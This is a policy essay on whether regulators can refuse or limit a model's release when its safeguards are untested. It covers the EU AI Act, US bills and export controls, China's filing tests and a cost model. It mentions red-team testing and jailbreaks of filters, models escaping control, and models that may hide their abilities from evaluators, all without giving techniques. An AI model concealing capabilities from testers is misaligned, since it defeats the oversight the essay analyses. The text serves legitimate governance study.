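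Developers and governments could learn more from the tests they already run if their teams attacked the same version of a model separately and compared their lists of weaknesses only at the end. If the company's team found 30 weaknesses and the government's found 12, with eight on both lists, the government's team would have added four that the company missed. The overlap could also be used to estimate the total. The company's team found eight of the government's 12, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all weaknesses, there would be about 45 in total. The two teams found 34 between them, so both would have missed about 11.

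Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. It works less well here because some weaknesses are much easier to find than others and both teams will tend to find the easy ones, so the true number left would probably be higher than 11. The test would still have found four extra weaknesses, though the company might have found some of them later. A developer could publish those two numbers without revealing how any of the attacks worked.

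## When a regulator could refuse market access over unverified mitigations

Suppose the model the government team tested, which exploited twenty-two of the forty flaws with its safeguards off, is nearly ready to go on sale. The developer has built a filter for hacking requests and reports that it blocks 99% of them, but nobody outside the company has tried to get past it. The regulator has good evidence that the model would be dangerous without the filter, but only the developer's word that the filter works.

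A regulator's power to refuse a release over an unverified mitigation depends on who carries the burden of proof. An unverified filter may work very well, so the missing verification leaves safety unproven but is not evidence of danger. Officials therefore cannot refuse the release on that basis if they have to prove that the public is in danger, but they can if the developer has to prove that the public is safe. Two regulators with the same evidence could properly reach opposite decisions because their rules place the burden differently.

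The burden of proof matters because neither the developer nor the regulator can prove its case outright. Requiring developers to prove that no bypass exists would keep every capable model off the market, while regulators could block almost no models if they first had to prove that a disaster was coming. A more workable law would require evidence the developer can supply, such as the results of 200 hours of attacks by a competent outside team.

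### Article 93, clause by clause

In Europe, the power to restrict a model comes from Article 93 of the AI Act, which lists the measures the European Commission may ask a developer to take "where necessary and appropriate".

Under point (a), the regulator can ask the developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and appointing a representative in the Union. Point (a) is of little use against a bad filter because it leaves out Article 55, which contains the safety duties for models with systemic risk.

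Point (b) is a better fit. The Commission can ask for mitigation measures once its own evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". The word "substantiated" puts the burden on the Commission. An official who knows only that nobody has tested the filter can't meet that standard, and must first have someone attack it. The power to demand access is useful here mainly because it lets the Commission get the evidence it lacks.

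Point (c) lets the Commission ask the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Unlike point (b), it has no condition of its own. Read literally, the Commission needs an evaluation and a substantiated concern to ask for a better filter under point (b), but can ask for the model to be withdrawn whenever it considers that necessary and appropriate. A court probably wouldn't accept that reading in full, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate and a withdrawal is much harsher than a repair. The missing condition could still matter if a developer obstructs the evaluation, because the Commission would then be unable to get the finding it needs under point (b). Without point (c), a developer could protect its model by keeping the testers out.

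These are all requests, so a developer that ignores one can keep selling the model. However, the European Commission can fine it up to 3% of turnover for not complying with an Article 93 measure, separately from any other breach.

The developer can also settle. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue. If the developer offers to adopt mitigations, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, under which a company can end an investigation by offering remedies, without a formal finding against it.

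This may be the most useful part of the article for an untested filter, because the developer could commit to having it tested. It could promise to sell only to vetted customers until an outside team had attacked the filter for 200 hours. A promise to "implement" a filter would add nothing, since the developer has already done that. Under the European Commission's July regulation, officials can reopen a closed fine proceeding if the developer breaks its commitments, if the measures don't work, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. They could show much more easily that a commitment had failed if it included a number.

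### Whether an untested filter breaks the law

In an emergency, Article 5(3) of the July regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The Commission must find an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also make a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that on a first look the developer appears to have broken the Act. A model that can break into hospital networks could plausibly meet the urgency condition. Whether failing to show that the filter works is a breach is a harder question.

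Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate the risks. If nobody had attacked the filter, even inside the company, the Commission would have a decent prima facie case against the developer. Even if its lawyers argued that the Act requires adversarial testing of "the model" and that the filter is separate software, the developer could hardly claim to have mitigated the risk without knowing whether the filter it relies on works.

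In the example, though, the developer did test the filter, and Article 55 doesn't require outside testing. The Code of Practice does, with exceptions. LawAI points out that the Code doesn't bind companies or courts, although together with the Commission's guidelines it is the most authoritative reading of the Act until a court rules. A signatory that skipped the outside test would break its commitment under the Code but wouldn't automatically breach the Act.

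The burden of proof also depends on whether the developer has signed the Code. A developer that follows neither the Code nor an official European standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. This is the closest the Act comes to making a frontier developer prove that it complies. If Meta, which has not signed, sold the model with a filter that only its own staff had tested, the Commission could respond that Meta hadn't demonstrated an adequate means of compliance. With Anthropic or OpenAI, which have signed, the Commission would first have to show that the company had departed from the Code, or explain why following the Code wasn't enough.

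A developer might also challenge the emergency power itself. The July regulation cites two provisions of the Act as its legal basis, one on how to conduct evaluations and one on the procedure for fines. Neither mentions keeping a model off the market. By contrast, the Digital Services Act itself authorizes the Commission to order interim measures. The first developer to receive an emergency order would probably challenge it on this ground and might well win. The regulation also sets no maximum length for an order, so an order is harder to defend as a temporary precaution.

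### Hearings and judges

A developer facing a fine can answer the Commission's preliminary findings in up to 50 pages plus annexes. The developer gets the documents the findings mention, with business secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the rest of the file. These rights are part of the fine procedure. The regulation doesn't describe a hearing before an interim order, but the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people a right to be heard before an authority takes a measure against them. The Commission would probably have to allow at least a few days for a reply unless the danger was immediate.

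The Court of Justice can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, which reproduces the explanatory text. When reviewing an order to withdraw a model, the judges would normally check whether the Commission got the facts and the law right, and whether a milder measure would have worked. Suing doesn't automatically suspend a decision, so the developer would have to ask the judges to suspend it. Because a full case can take years and a model may sell for only months, the ruling on that request would often settle the matter in practice.

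The procedure might go as follows for the model with twenty-two exploits. The developer has signed the Code and puts the model on sale in June. The Commission asks for the filter's test records and finds that the developer's own staff wrote all 5,000 requests. Because the records don't show whether the developer complies, the Commission consults the member states' board and appoints two experts to attack the filter. They find a universal jailbreak after six hours. The Commission can then ask the developer to strengthen the filter under point (b) and, under point (c), to sell only to vetted customers until the stronger filter is ready.

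If the experts had found nothing after 200 hours, the filter would have been verified and the Commission would have had little reason to intervene. The lack of testing was enough to justify an investigation, but any restriction had to be based on the test result. The main exceptions are a developer that blocks the test and a non-signatory that can't demonstrate compliance. If the model were wholly new and still unreleased, the Commission would probably have to wait for the launch or risk using its disputed emergency power.

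### American law and the bills before Congress

American officials have fewer formal powers over releases but have gone further with them. Executive Order 14409 rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. According to Just Security, the administration couldn't lawfully have created such a requirement without an existing or new statute. Yet ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. Hyperdimensional notes that, under the published policy, Anthropic should have felt free to release Fable without explicit approval.

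The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that this order, the limited release of GPT-5.6 and the secret testing framework together amount to licensing. The think tank says the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but that the secrecy leaves room for abuse.

The Fable order is the closest any government is publicly known to have come to refusing market access over a safeguard. Officials acted on a reported bypass, which was some evidence that the safeguard was weak. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* still calls the decision arbitrary, because there was no formal testing process or agreed threshold. Other critics, quoted in Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, call the controls "a prior restraint on expression justified by speculative risk". American courts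 rarely allow prior restraints, which are bans on speech before publication, but how far a model counts as speech is unsettled.

Several bills would settle the burden of proof by statute. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment. Developers would have had to hand over weights and training data on request, and deploying without taking part would have cost them at least $1 million a day. The bill set no result that a model had to achieve, so a developer that took part could have released a model that failed every test. The department would also have had to draw up a plan for permanent oversight within about a year, which might have added a pass mark.

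Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, the main bill now before Congress, in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in committee. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only on a new finding. The developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The penalty for violating an order would be up to $10 million a day.

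An untested filter might be enough to justify refusing market access, depending on how judges read the word "imminent". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in one incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Under that wording, the risk must be present or impending, but the harm could be some way off. A secretary could argue that a model with serious hacking capabilities, on sale behind an untested filter, is a present risk. The secretary would lose if a judge instead gave "imminent" its everyday meaning.

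The bill also lets an order apply only to certain users or uses, or only while specified safeguards are absent. The secretary could therefore let vetted security firms use the model but bar general sale until the developer had a tested filter. The largest developers would have to retain a licensed verifier and give it access to their unredacted records and systems. The verifier's reports would describe any material limits on that access, which would at least put on record that a filter had gone untested.

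Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, uses similar damage thresholds but would make blocking a model much harder. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and show a foreseeable and imminent risk from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. No other agency could suspend a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking might do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the bill does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale.

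Under that draft, the untested filter would almost certainly stay on the market, because a judge can't conclude from missing test results that a catastrophe is imminent. Only four months earlier, Quartz (2026) had reported Anthropic's call for government power to block or delay dangerous deployments. The fear behind the company's change is reasonable, since officials had withdrawn its product overnight without giving details, and having to convince a judge would have forced them to show their evidence. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who says the draft leaves out some of what the company would ultimately like to see in law. But the rewrite Anthropic has promised concerns the bill's effect on state laws and would not change the burden of proof.

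### China's filing tests

In China, release already depends on passing set tests. Since August 2023, companies have had to file with the internet regulator and submit a safety assessment before offering the mainland public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. The burden of proof is on the company, though it may carry out the assessment itself. Officials also test the models directly by prompting them.

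A technical standard from February 2024 lists what the assessment must contain. A national standard with broadly similar tests replaced it in November 2025. Under the 2024 standard, the company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks and draws at least 1,000 of them, and the model must answer at least 90% acceptably. The company also draws at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and at least 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Reviewers check at least 4,000 samples of the training data, and 96% must be acceptable.

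Most of this testing measures what the model is willing to write. The risks it covers include undermining state power, harming the country's image, discrimination, and infringing copyright or privacy. The 2024 standard tells companies to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it sets no tests for them. The model with twenty-two exploits could pass without anyone testing whether it can break into a network.

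The pass marks would also be far too loose for severe harms, because a model can answer 15 of the 300 forbidden questions and still pass. That may be tolerable for rude or embarrassing content, but one correct recipe for a pathogen could be enough for a disaster. The 300 questions the model should answer are useful, though, because they stop a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the filing, so a government can evidently make release conditional on tests without stopping releases. A Western regulator could copy the procedure, but would have to replace nearly all the questions.

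### The drug-approval comparison

American drug law requires manufacturers to show that a new drug is safe, and a cautious AI regulator would want a similar rule for AI developers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must refuse a new drug if tests show that it is unsafe or if they "do not show that such drug is safe".

Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, kept thalidomide off the American market because she found the evidence of its safety too thin. An American company applied in September 1960 to sell the drug, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under the law at the time, it could go on sale automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey kept returning the application as incomplete and asking for more evidence. Nobody at the agency, including Kelsey, knew that the drug caused birth defects. Doctors abroad discovered the link in late 1961, and the company withdrew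 its application the following March. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide but very few in the United States, where doctors had received it only for trials.

In 1962, Congress also required drug makers to show in well-controlled studies that their drugs work. This second duty may be the better model for AI. Lyons argues that nobody can certify a language model as safe, which is a strong objection to requiring proof that the whole model is safe. But the claim that a filter stops hacking requests is much narrower, and outsiders can test it, just as they can test whether a pill lowers blood pressure. A law could require the developer to prove that claim only when the model's abilities make the filter necessary.

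The evidence would go out of date faster than a drug trial's results, because attackers look for ways round a filter and share what they find. Delay also does harm. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the new rules had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the American market, with little improvement in their quality. Others dispute how much of the fall the law caused. But officials do have more reason to fear approving a harmful drug than delaying a good one, because the public blames them for the harmful drug, while patients who die waiting rarely know that a drug could have helped them. Similarly, if an AI regulator held back a model that would have found a flaw in a hospital's software, the hospital would never learn that the model could have prevented a later break-in.

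Drug regulators have options between full approval and refusal. They let makers test a drug on small groups before larger ones, and since 1992 the FDA has allowed some drugs for serious diseases onto the market on early evidence while the maker finishes its studies. Some makers then took years to finish, and an AI regulator that accepts a promise to verify mitigations later could face similar delays.

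### A developer that put the burden on itself

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons than it had used before, and with tighter security for the model's weights. It adopted the safeguards because it could not rule out that the model crossed the danger threshold in its own policy, as it had done for earlier models, though it had not established that the model did cross it. In one trial, people with the model scored about two and a half times as high on plans for acquiring a biological weapon as people with only the internet.

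Anthropic therefore treated missing evidence of safety as a reason to act, though no regulator required it to. But it was less cautious about the safeguards than about the model's capability, since it released the model the same day. Government testers later got past the filters. A regulator could adopt Anthropic's rule for deciding when a model needs strong safeguards, but it would still need a rule for deciding whether to let people use the model before anyone has checked those safeguards.

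### Weighing the risk against the wait

A simple rule is to refuse or limit a release when

p × H > C.

Here p is the chance that the mitigation fails against real attackers, H is the expected harm if it does, and C is the cost of waiting for verification. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would have verifiers make a related comparison. They would find mitigation acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

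Suppose the filter in the example has a 20% chance of failing, and a failure would cause €500 million of harm before the developer noticed and repaired it. Testing the filter would take 30 days and cost customers and the developer €60 million in lost use. The expected harm is €100 million, which is more than the cost of testing, so the rule favours waiting.

But the rule assumes that testing during the wait catches every bad filter. If the test catches only a share d of them, waiting prevents only that share of the harm, and the condition becomes d × p × H > C. With a test that catches 90%, waiting prevents €90 million of expected harm and is worth the cost. With one that catches 50%, it prevents €50 million, and the regulator should allow the model onto the market. If nobody is going to test the filter during the wait, d is zero and refusal only delays the release.

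The regulator can also limit the release to vetted customers for the 30 days. Suppose these customers account for 70% of the model's value, so the cost of delay falls to €18 million. Suppose also that they could do €50 million of harm in that time if the filter failed. The table adds the cost of delay to the expected harm, assuming the developer can repair a fault as soon as testers find it.

| Decision | Total expected cost if the test catches 90% of bad filters | If it catches 50% |
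|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | €100 million | €100 million |
| Hold the model for 30 days | €70 million | €110 million |
| Release to vetted customers for 30 days, then to everyone | €38 million | €78 million |

Staged release does best in both columns, but only because the vetting works. If the vetted customers included enough criminals or careless employees to raise their share of the harm above €210 million, holding the model would be cheaper than staged release when the better test is used.

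The estimate of p, the probability that the filter fails, deserves the most suspicion. Holding the model beats releasing it to everyone once p exceeds about 13% with the better test, or 24% with the weaker one, and reasonable officials could easily disagree by that much. The UK institute's record of jailbreaking every system it tested doesn't settle the value of p. If "fails" means that an expert can eventually get through, p is close to one for every filter. It should mean that the people likely to do harm would get through in the time they are willing to spend, which is harder to estimate.

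H should include only the harm that this model adds. If criminals could soon get the same help from an open model, holding this one back would prevent only a few months of extra harm. Refusing access could also do damage beyond the lost use. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American limits on release could slow innovation and help Chinese rivals. But if the developer plans to publish the weights, users could leave out the filter, so p is effectively one and the regulator has to decide whether the model is acceptable without it.

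A regulator could also justify almost any refusal by including an unlikely catastrophe in its estimate of expected harm. A one-in-100,000 chance of €20 trillion in damage adds €200 million, twice the expected harm in the example. Regulators should still count such risks, because they are a large part of the case for regulating frontier models. But they should list the expected harm from these risks separately, with their evidence for it, so that a court can see how much of the decision depends on it.

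### What a defensible refusal would need

A refusal is much easier to defend if independent testers have shown that the model can do serious harm with its safeguards off. Otherwise, the safeguards may be guarding against an ability the model doesn't have. But a regulator who waits for a demonstration may approve the models that hide their abilities best. Anthropic's approach to Opus 4, which calls for safeguards once tests can no longer rule out the danger, reduces this risk but will also burden some harmless models.

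Before refusing market access, the regulator should have said what would count as verification, including which version to test, what access testers need and how much effort they must make. No such standard existed when officials ordered Fable off the market. Developers would respond to a standard by building filters to pass that particular test. Publishing the required effort but keeping the attacks secret would help, although a developer that has been tested twice will have a fair idea of what to expect.

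A regulator also shouldn't refuse market access when it is to blame for the missing evidence. If a developer offers access in May and the testers are busy until September, a refusal penalizes the company for the government's hiring problems. A deadline like the one Kelsey faced would protect developers by letting a model go on sale unless officials objected in time. But an understaffed agency would then let through models it had no time to test, and developers could exploit this by submitting several at once. Limiting sales to vetted customers until the testers catch up is probably the least bad option.

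Officials should restrict access only as far as the missing evidence requires. If the hacking filter is the only doubtful safeguard, they can limit hacking-related uses and leave other uses unrestricted. The Center for American Progress points out that even limited restrictions could be abused, because an administration that chooses the early users could give a new model to its own party's national committee and withhold it from the other party's. Published criteria for choosing those users would make such favouritism easier to challenge.

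Finally, the order should expire unless officials renew it on new evidence, and a judge should be able to overturn it. Neither protection is quick enough to prevent all abuse. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, argues that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order could last 45 days before anyone had to make a final finding. In that time, a small developer could lose its customers to a rival, even if it later won in court.
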